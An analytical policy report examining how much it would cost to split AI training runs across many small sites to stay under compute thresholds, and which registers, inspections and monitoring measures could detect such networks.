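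Another factor, χ, accounts for models that are too small for the computation spent on them. Multiplying the single-site equivalent by χ gives the computation a single site would need to train an equally good model of the best size.

Each site in the model has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbps connection with 100 milliseconds of latency. The chip limit is based on speed with 16-bit numbers, but most of the modeled sites calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' speed. The developer can choose among several kinds of chips and has up to 740 days to train.

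### Where the 740 days come from

A developer gains from waiting if chips are improving quickly enough. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when to start a run that must finish by a fixed deadline. If a developer buys chips at time S, and the computation per dollar grows at a rate g, the total computation per dollar by the deadline T is proportional to:

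e^(g × S) × (T − S)

The first part grows as the developer waits for better chips, and the second shrinks because less time is left to use them. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g. With a longer run, the developer would have done better to start later. Better software and larger budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates are added to that of hardware:

longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

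Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Rahman chose the treaty's growth factors after corresponding with its authors:

| | Hardware | Software | Spending | Sum of rates | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the treaty | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 740 days |
| At present rates | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 4.5 months |

The treaty is meant to stop progress in hardware and algorithms altogether, but Rahman assumes it would only slow it.

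The present-day limit is probably too short for a network of small sites. Rising budgets are a reason to wait only if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start, as Sevilla and colleagues point out. A developer who can add chips during a run can spend new money as it arrives. Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its update for this reason and gets a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Leaving them out would lengthen the treaty limit only from 740 days to about 790.

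The formula also assumes that progress is steady and that the developer buys its chips rather than renting them and cares only about computation per dollar. Sevilla and colleagues expect it to overestimate the length of real runs, partly because uncertainty discourages developers from committing money for so long.

Limiting training to 4.5 months instead of 740 days would cut each site's work to less than a fifth, so a developer would need 5.4 times as many sites to do the same number of operations. The actual number of sites would be higher, because adding replicas also makes each operation less useful.

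Rahman argues that the modeled networks would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months. This can hold for a large network and a low threshold, but not for the smallest network for each threshold. The 34 sites that match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 740 days would perform only 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations in six months.

### Sites and hardware cost

The table gives the cheapest network that Rahman found for each target. Targets that are not based on a threshold are the published or estimated training computation of well-known models.

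| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips per site | Parameters | η | χ | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed treaty) | 2 | 16 H100s | 91 billion | 0.80 | 0.98 | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.60 | 0.96 | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.37 | 0.63 | $30.7 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 16 GH200s | 160 billion | 0.26 | 0.37 | $91.3 million |
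| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 50 A100s | 250 billion | 0.15 | 0.32 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 16 H100s | 180 billion | 0.42 | 0.29 | $2.32 billion |
| 10²⁶ (SB 53) | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 180 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | $3.80 billion |

In the first three networks, every site holds a replica and synchronizes directly with all the others. The networks with 101 and 625 sites also have one replica per site, but arrange the sites in groups. In the two largest, each replica is split across a pipeline of two sites.

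GH200s and A100s appear because they have more memory than H100s per unit of computing speed. Sixteen GH200s hold 2,304 GB and fifty A100s hold 4,000 GB, compared with 1,280 GB for sixteen H100s. The extra memory lets a site train a larger model. Larger models lose less when training is split among replicas and are less overtrained, which can outweigh the chips' drawbacks. The A100 does not support 8-bit training, so a site with 50 of them does half as much work as one with 16 GH200s.

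Rahman multiplies the price of each chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the equipment that joins servers into a cluster. At $28,000 per GH200, the hardware for one site costs about $904,000, and the hardware for 34 sites costs $30.7 million.

These are the costs of matching a single-site run of the target size, not of crossing a legal threshold. Laws that set a threshold in FLOP count every operation, including those that a split run wastes. The 34-site network performs 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the EU threshold. The 625-site network performs 2.5 × 10²⁶, well above SB 53's threshold, although Rahman lists it as equivalent to a single-site run of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Rahman's $3.8 billion figure for SB 53 is the cost of matching a single-site run at that law's threshold. A developer who splits a run would therefore come under these laws with a weaker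 model than a developer who trains at a single site.

### Equipment compared with one cluster

Rahman doesn't list how much equipment a single cluster would need for the same results, but it can be worked out from the figures above. Suppose every chip runs at 40% of its peak speed for 740 days. Sixteen GH200s have a combined peak of 31.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a site performs:

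31.7 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ operations

Multiplying by 34 sites and an η of 0.37 gives 1.0 × 10²⁵, which matches Rahman's result. The same assumptions reproduce all but the last two rows of the table. The next table compares each network with a single cluster that runs for the same time at the same speed. Its figures are calculated from Rahman's published results and have not been checked against the simulator's code.

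| Target (FLOP) | Chip capacity relative to one cluster | Relative to one cluster training an equally good model of the best size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 trillion |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 4.3 | 29 trillion |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 | 11 | 85 trillion |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 | 20 | 166 trillion |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 35 | 120 | 144 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 38 | 180 | 235 trillion |

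The penalty can be larger in cost than in capacity. At the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a cluster of H100s with the same useful output would cost about $38 million at Rahman's prices. The network of A100 sites has 6.6 times the capacity but costs almost 12 times as much, because A100s provide less capacity per dollar.

The clusters in this comparison are small by frontier standards. Over 740 days, about 200 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 2,000 could complete one of 10²⁶. At Colossus's 1.5 kW per chip, these clusters would draw 0.3 MW and 3 MW.

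### Idle chips in the pipeline networks

The two largest networks need far more equipment than their η suggests. The network of 4,706 sites has an η of 0.39, which would normally mean 2.5 times the capacity of one cluster, but it needs 38 times. At 40% of peak speed, its chips could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 740 days. Rahman's result implies only 2.5 × 10²⁶, a fifteenth as many, so the chips average less than 3% of their peak speed.

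The overtraining ratios confirm this. Rahman gives a ratio of 51 for the largest network, which means its model trains on 51 times the ideal number of tokens per parameter. That ideal works out to about 26, so a model with 180 billion parameters would train on roughly 235 trillion tokens, which again takes 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The likely cause is the traffic between the two sites of each pipeline. Suppose the model is 12,288 wide, like GPT-3, since the two are about the same size. Each site takes 43 microseconds to process a token, but uploading the token's 16-bit activations at 100 Mbps takes 2 milliseconds, or 46 times as long. If the simulator compresses activations about threefold, the upload still takes 15 times as long as the calculation.

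Slow chips also help explain why η is higher in these networks than in the one with 625 sites. Each training step takes so long that three local steps, instead of 19, cover the time needed to send an update. Fewer local steps make each operation more useful. Because η measures the value of the work done and not the amount, it rises even while the chips sit idle.

The costs of $2.32 billion and $3.80 billion therefore depend heavily on how far sites can compress activations. If 100-fold compression worked as well as Ramasinghe and colleagues report, transfers would no longer delay the chips, and the cost could fall by up to a factor of 15. Tests by Janson and colleagues suggest, however, that the model would lose much of its quality.

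### The effect of overtraining

At 10²⁴ FLOP, overtraining hardly matters, because the 91-billion-parameter model that fits at a site is close to the best size. At 10²⁵ FLOP, overtraining raises the required capacity from 2.7 times that of one cluster to 4.3 times, and at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, from 6.6 times to 20 times. The network that matches 10²⁶ FLOP before adjusting for overtraining produces a model only as good as one a single site could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the computation used for GPT-4. This network costs 8.6 times as much as the 625-site network and provides 1.7 times the quality-adjusted computation.

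Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when overtraining is modest, since developers often deliberately overtrain a model to make it cheaper to use. The 10²⁵ network trains on seven times the ideal amount of data for its model's size, less than the tenfold ratio of Llama 3 70B, so much of its χ may not be a real loss. The larger networks have ratios of 26 to 51, which are harder to justify this way.

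The size of the adjustment also depends on the scaling law. With exponents of 0.35 for both model size and data, χ would be 0.72 instead of 0.63 at 10²⁵, and 0.28 instead of 0.21 at 10²⁶. Rahman notes that the published exponents come from runs of up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that larger runs could perform better or worse than predicted.

Finding enough data is a more serious problem. Rahman says the largest networks would need tens of trillions of different tokens, already more than anyone has collected from the open web. The overtraining ratios imply far more, 144 to 235 trillion tokens for the three largest networks. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. The 10²⁶ network would have to go through a dataset of that size about 16 times, and the model would learn less with each repetition. Neither η nor χ includes this loss.

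### Cost at different bandwidths

Rahman also calculated the cheapest network that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP at faster and slower connection speeds. The last column compares each network's cost with that of a single cluster of H100s, about $10 million.

| Connection | Sites | Local steps (H) | η | Hardware cost | Relative to one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | 4 | 0.42 | $2.79 billion | 280 |
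| 30 Mbps | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | $118.6 million | 12 |
| Chinese average (207 down, 47 up) | 38 | 25 | 0.33 | $34.3 million | 3.4 |
| US average (310 down, 57 up) | 34 | 20 | 0.36 | $30.7 million | 3.1 |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | $30.7 million | 3.1 |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | $18.6 million | 1.9 |
| 1 Gbps | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | $12.9 million | 1.3 |

The average US connection gives almost the same result as 100 Mbps in both directions. Its uploads are slower but its downloads are faster, so an upload followed by a download takes only 4% longer.

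Between 30 Mbps and 1 Gbps, the number of local steps is roughly inversely proportional to the bandwidth, because a site with a slower connection has to train longer to cover each transfer. Longer rounds make training less efficient, so the developer has to add more sites, and the additional replicas reduce efficiency further. At 1 Gbps these losses are small, and splitting the run adds only about 30% to the cost of the hardware.

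At 10 Mbps, the cost is almost 24 times the cost at 30 Mbps. The cheapest network at that speed is a pipeline, in which the chips sit idle nearly all the time, waiting for transfers. Repeating the calculation for one cluster shows that the sites perform only about 1% of the operations they could. The pipeline holds a model with 310 billion parameters, trained close to the ideal ratio, and its quality-adjusted computation is about 50% higher than at 30 Mbps, but that explains only a small part of the difference in cost.

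The jump may also depend on the assumed 150-fold compression. Rahman says that networks with less bandwidth could still work with stronger compression and more local steps, but Sarfi and colleagues' results suggest that this combination would harm the model.

### The evidence for the efficiency factors

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulator extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. The 34-site network has about twice the experimental maximum of 16 replicas, the 625-site network has 39 times as many, and the largest pipeline network has 147 times as many.

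Other estimates help show how reliable the replica penalty is. Epoch AI extends its factor of 1.5 for eight replicas to larger numbers of replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues later measured losses for up to 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, which can be converted to a penalty by the method used earlier for AdamW at 64 replicas. The table compares the extra computation in each case. Rahman's networks have 7, 34 and 101 sites.

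| Replicas | Rahman | Epoch AI | Measured with AdamW | Measured with SPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| About 32 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| About 100 | 3.9 | 2.5 | more than 8 | 2.4 |

Rahman's estimate is slightly above both measured results at about eight replicas and falls between them at about 32 and 100. The comparison is rough, because the measured runs used 30 local steps and a model about 300 times smaller than Rahman's, and the penalty shrinks as models grow. It still suggests Rahman's figures are reasonable for up to about 100 sites, but could be too high for a developer who used the best optimizer. No experiment has used anywhere near the 1,440 and 2,353 replicas in the pipeline networks.

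Pipelines add another uncertainty. With conservative assumptions, Rahman finds that a pipeline of eight sites has an η_act of about 0.56, equivalent to losing 8% of the computation at each of the seven boundaries. The quality-adjusted computation of a network with 2,000 sites would then be 49% lower than in Rahman's best guess. MAPL, the best method in the tests by Janson and colleagues, lost about 11% per boundary, and Subspace Networks lost far more.

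The 1% penalty for compression, which Rahman took from Covenant-72B, also looks low. When Sarfi and colleagues trained small models with 15 local steps, compressing 16-bit updates 146-fold raised the training loss by about 0.03 compared with uncompressed DiLoCo, which corresponds to roughly 30% more computation. If that held for large models, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would need about 3.5 times the capacity of one cluster instead of 2.7 times.

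Rahman replies to such doubts that the extrapolations are typically pessimistic and that distributed training is still improving. Rahman also cites Covenant-72B, which matched LLaMA-2-70B with fewer training tokens and used compression nearly ten times stronger than the simulator had assumed. But Rahman raised the simulator's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold because of this run, so the run isn't an independent test of the new setting. The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B is also weak evidence, because Covenant-72B was trained on newer, better-filtered data.

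Rahman concludes that small sites can cross the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, and that only the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain. The conclusion about thresholds is robust, because a network could still perform the operations that the rules count even if the estimate of η were far off. The costs are less certain than Rahman suggests. The paper says that hardware costs do not depend on how a higher loss is converted into extra computation, but η itself relies on such a conversion because the experiments used to estimate it measured losses.

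### Slow sites and slow chips

In the simulator, all sites finish each round at the same time. Rahman argues that existing methods can handle failures and late updates, for example by synchronizing once 90% of the replicas have sent their updates and adding the rest to the next round. If repairs took one day, about 0.75% of sites would be down at a time, so failures alone would add little to the penalty. Large differences in speed between sites would add more.

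The assumed speed of the chips matters more. During split training, chips ran at 36 to 41% of their peak 16-bit speed in INTELLECT-1, but at only about 24% in Covenant-72B. Reaching 40% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak, would be harder. If small sites ran at 24% and a single cluster at 40%, the small sites would need 4.5 times the cluster's capacity at 10²⁵, up from 2.7 times, before counting the losses from the extra replicas.

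The simulator also covers only pretraining, which Rahman considers the hardest phase to split. If half the computation were reinforcement learning, with a 10% penalty, the overall multiple at 10²⁵ would be 1.9 instead of 2.7.

### Electricity, buildings, repairs and staff

Rahman's costs cover only hardware. A rough estimate of the other costs is possible for the 34-site network, using 24 kW per site, the Llama 3.1 failure rate and several illustrative assumptions:

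- **Electricity** costs 15 cents per kWh. Small sites use a third more than a large data center for the same chips because their cooling is less efficient. This would be the case if cooling and other overheads added 60% to the electricity used by the computers at a small site, and 20% at a large one.
- **Buildings** cost $9 million per MW, the figure implied by Epoch AI's plan for 10 GW of linked campuses.
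- **Spare parts** are needed for one failure in five, each time a new chip. Over 740 days, that means replacing 7% of the chips.
- **Staff** cost $150,000 per person per year, with three people for the small sites and one for the cluster.

| | 34 small sites | One cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $30.7 million | $10.0 million |
| Buildings | $7.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Electricity | $2.9 million | $0.8 million |
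| Spare chips | $1.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Staff | $0.9 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $42.9 million | $14.1 million |

The network still costs about three times as much as the cluster. Most of these costs grow with the number of chips, so they increase both totals by a similar proportion. Less efficient cooling adds only $0.7 million, about 2% of the network's total. The actual cost of buildings could be quite different, since a small site might use an existing room or need a new electricity supply.

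Repairs are harder to organize across separate sites than in a data center, which can keep one stock of spare parts for all its chips. At the Llama 3.1 failure rate, the 34 sites together would have a failure about every four days. Keeping a spare eight-chip server at every site would add 50% to the cost of the hardware, and under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents the spare might count toward the site's total. Keeping spares in one central place is much cheaper, even if each repair then takes a day.

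Larger networks need many more people. The 4,706 sites needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would have about 36 failures a day. If every failure required a visit and a technician could make two visits per working day, the network would need about 28 technicians for repairs, not counting long journeys between sites. Installing the equipment would take more labor, about 200 person-years at ten working days per site. This would cost $31 million, which is less than 1% of the hardware cost.

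MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarized the research before the paper came out, predicted that a secret network would have tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians for setup and maintenance. The largest network in the paper has fewer than 5,000 sites. Rahman also expects a split run to need a much larger team than a single data center, but sees this mainly as a risk to secrecy, because any team member could report the operation.

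## How size limits and inspections change the cost

The sites in Rahman's networks are small to stay within the proposed treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A higher limit would allow fewer, larger sites, which would reduce the efficiency penalty.

### Thresholds for runs and for clusters

Some rules apply to a training run once its total FLOP passes a threshold. Others require owners to report any cluster above a certain speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with both kinds of threshold.

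| Rule | Status | Training runs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Report above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast links |
| EU AI Act | In force | Safety evaluations above 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | Transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶ | None |
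| Proposed treaty | Draft | Monitoring above 10²², ban above 10²⁴, ban on further training of existing models above 10²³ | Register above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory |

Sources differ on the link speed in the US order. Rahman gives 300 Gbps for both the order and its proposed implementing rule, while Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives 100 Gbps for the order.

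The order's cluster threshold would hardly have forced anyone to split a run. The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 150 MW. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The treaty's limit is about 6,300 times lower.

The EU and California laws have no cluster threshold. Rahman's costs for exceeding their FLOP thresholds, $31 million and $3.8 billion, assume that the treaty's limit on sites also applies. Without that limit, a developer could do an unreported run of 10²⁵ FLOP on one cluster of about 200 H100s for roughly $10 million. The penalties under California's SB 53, up to $1 million, also give a developer little financial reason to spend billions on avoiding the law.

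Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own computation figures. None of them has an independent technical way to check those figures or find unreported runs.

### Why the treaty's limit is 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents partly because of how long a cluster that size would take to reach the treaty's other thresholds. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

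The two-year figure assumes each site works alone. The table shows roughly how many sites, working together, could pass each threshold in one year at the same speed per chip. It counts only operations and leaves out all losses from splitting.

| Limit per site (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 16 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
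| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The penalty grows with the number of sites, because each site usually adds another replica. Larger sites can also hold larger models. At 14 bytes per parameter, 100 H100s have enough memory for about 570 billion parameters, so a developer would have much less need to overtrain a small model or build a pipeline between sites.

Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double the number of sites and, if the sites used H100s, halve the largest model each could hold to about 45 billion parameters. But smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think data centers with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

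Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. This is one reason the treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms.

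### The limit on memory

The treaty first defined a cluster only by its computing speed, so chips with a lot of memory for their speed could hold much larger models without reaching the limit. In April 2026, MIRI announced that it had added a limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners would have to register a cluster that exceeded either limit.

The effect depends on the chip. This table applies both limits to the three chips in Rahman's cheapest networks:

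| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their memory | Most chips under both limits | Their speed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 16 |
| GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 | 8 |
| A100 | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 | 5 |

Rahman estimates that the memory limit reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. In its announcement, published a month before Rahman's paper, MIRI said the cost would nearly double.

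The number of sites can rise much faster than the cost because each site has fewer chips. Dividing groups of 50 A100s into groups of 16 takes 3.1 times as many sites for the same number of chips. Five times as many sites would then contain 60% more chips, close to Rahman's 50%. If the original sites used GH200s, however, five times as many sites would contain 2.5 times as many chips. Rahman does not describe the networks behind the two estimates, so the estimates may refer to different cases.

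The memory limit raises costs only between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, where the cheapest designs use GH200s or A100s. Rahman's cheapest network for 10²⁴ FLOP has two sites with 16 H100s each, which is exactly the permitted amount of memory, so it would still cost $1.6 million. The network for 10²⁶ FLOP also uses H100s, and the limit would not raise its cost either.

The change would require few other owners to register. Rahman notes that research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory, stay well below the limit. A server with eight B200s would need registration, but its speed already puts it above 16 H100-equivalents.

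### Registers of chips

Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to locate all clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

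A register makes splitting harder because a split run needs more chips, and whoever runs it has to obtain the extra ones without the authorities noticing. Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP has 544 chips, while a single cluster would need about 200. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the network has about 75,000 chips and the single cluster about 2,000.

But a register would have to be nearly complete to prevent the smaller runs. By Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock, the network for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about one in 200 AI chips, and the network for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about one in 29,000. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

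Future chips could help by proving where they are. In one proposal that Rahman describes, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far apart they can be. If the round trip took 1 millisecond over fiber, the chip could be at most about 100 km away. Under another proposal, chips would stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed their licenses.

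These features would come too late for the chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location.

### Whistleblowers and inspections

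Anyone on the large team behind a split run could report it, so Rahman recommends a reward program like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorized training runs. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers calls whistleblower protections easy to introduce because they need no new technology.

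Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to places that inspectors suspect. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, would approve them. The United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022.

The chance that at least one site is discovered rises quickly with the number of sites. Suppose each site has the same small, independent chance of being discovered during the run, whether through a whistleblower, an inspection or a suspicious purchase. The per-site percentages are illustrative, and the site counts come from Rahman's networks.

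| Target | Sites | Chance of discovering at least one, at 0.1% per site | At 1% per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 3% | 29% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 46% | 99.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If one discovery ended the run and the developer lost all its hardware, the average spending per completed run would be:

hardware cost ÷ (1 − chance of discovery)

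A 0.1% risk at each site raises the expected cost of the 34-site network only slightly, from $30.7 million to about $32 million. The expected cost rises from $441 million to about $825 million for the 625-site network, and from $3.8 billion to more than $400 billion for the largest. For large networks, even a small risk at each site can therefore add more to the expected cost than all the technical losses.

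Discovering one site might not end a training run. Rahman says inspectors who find a small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network. Training with methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can also continue after losing some sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. The sites' risks of discovery are also correlated, because one technician or supplier may know about many of them.

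A shorter run gives investigators less time but needs more sites. Thirty-four sites running for two years and 68 sites running for one year both total 68 site-years. If the risk at each site grew steadily with time, halving the length of the run would not reduce the total risk. The additional replicas would also make training less efficient.

Authorities could also find a network through its large purchases. Rahman expects them to notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware, much as banks and regulators detect people who split large payments to avoid reporting rules. This method would be less reliable for the $1.6 million network.

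### Limits on network speed

Slower connections would make a split run much more expensive, but Rahman rejects limits on ordinary internet speed. A 30 Mbps limit would cut the average US download speed by about 90%. If ordinary customers could still buy fast connections, so could the developer, because a better connection costs almost nothing compared with a site's hardware. Authorities could not audit every broadband customer.

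Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Providers cannot read encrypted data, and each site would use less than 40 Mbps, well within the capacity of an average household connection.

Limits on traffic between servers are more practical inside data centers that inspectors already monitor. Ordinary training requires far more communication between servers than running a finished model does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Traffic between the servers averaged about 2 GB per second when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model and about 10 kB per second when they answered text requests. Generating images took up to 700 kB per second. A limit of 1 MB per second therefore allowed all the normal uses they tested but made ordinary training impractically slow.

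Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested a basic version of DiLoCo with 500 local steps. It reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronization still reached 150 to 200 MB per second, and the monitor detected it. Methods that compress updates 100-fold would bring traffic much closer to the detection limit, and they warn that future training methods might stay below it. Their monitoring software ran on the owner's computers, so the owner could have falsified its readings.

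### Runs split among cloud providers

A developer could also rent chips from several cloud providers instead of buying them. If it used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of four providers, it would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP at every one, but the run would total 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that regulators could probably detect this, whether the parts ran one after another or at the same time.

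Their method depends on five conditions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training.
- Providers record the hardware, time and network traffic that each job uses, without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify their customers' identities.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

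Providers already collect most of the technical records but share few of them. Seferis and Fist consider the main obstacle political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Kryś and colleagues agree that detecting parallel runs would be hard without such sharing and wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

Software that identifies training jobs from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. Even at that accuracy, it can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software classified 95% of each group correctly, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Accuracy also falls when a run is divided among providers. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers try to evade it.

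Seferis and Fist would consider their method successful if it forced a split run to take three years or more, because other developers would have better models by then. This condition fits today's market better than a treaty that stopped progress, since under such a treaty other developers would not pull ahead. Their method also does not cover the privately owned sites in Rahman's model, because no cloud provider keeps records of them.

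### Disagreement over deterrence

The added cost alone would deter few developers at low thresholds. Rahman's figures imply that splitting adds less than $0.5 million to the hardware cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, about $20 million at 10²⁵ and about $3.7 billion at 10²⁶. Rahman considers the extra cost unattractive to companies today but thinks they might pay it if regulation blocked their usual way of training.

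*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses mainly on governments, which may care less about cost. It predicts that a country secretly breaking a ban on large runs would probably spread the training over many sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centers, and the paper gives groups of 5,000 chips as an example. This prediction is a judgment and doesn't include an estimate of the efficiency penalty a government would accept.

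Rahman's own ratings of the possible measures also distinguish between governments and others. They are judgments and not measurements:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
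| Internet speed limits | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Whistleblower programs have a low rating against governments because a program in one country cannot easily reach or protect people working on another country's secret project.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is more optimistic. It reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz believe only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity for frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI also sees chip supply as the main obstacle to large training runs over the internet, although he was writing mostly about volunteer networks.

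These arguments are strongest for frontier models, whose computing needs keep growing. Transformer assumes that each site would still be too large to hide, or that small sites would need conspicuous new fiber cables. Neither applies to Rahman's 34-site network, which needs only 544 chips and ordinary internet connections. A country could therefore track everyone able to train a frontier model and still miss a run above a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

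Kryś and colleagues expect better training methods to make rules based on large clusters less reliable, but they do not think computing power will stop mattering. A split run still needs at least as many operations as a run at one site, and the companies with the most chips can also adopt any improvement in split training. Kryś and colleagues therefore still support export controls on chips, and suggest that policymakers also consider memory speed and the links inside servers, which a developer needs even when the connections between sites are slow.
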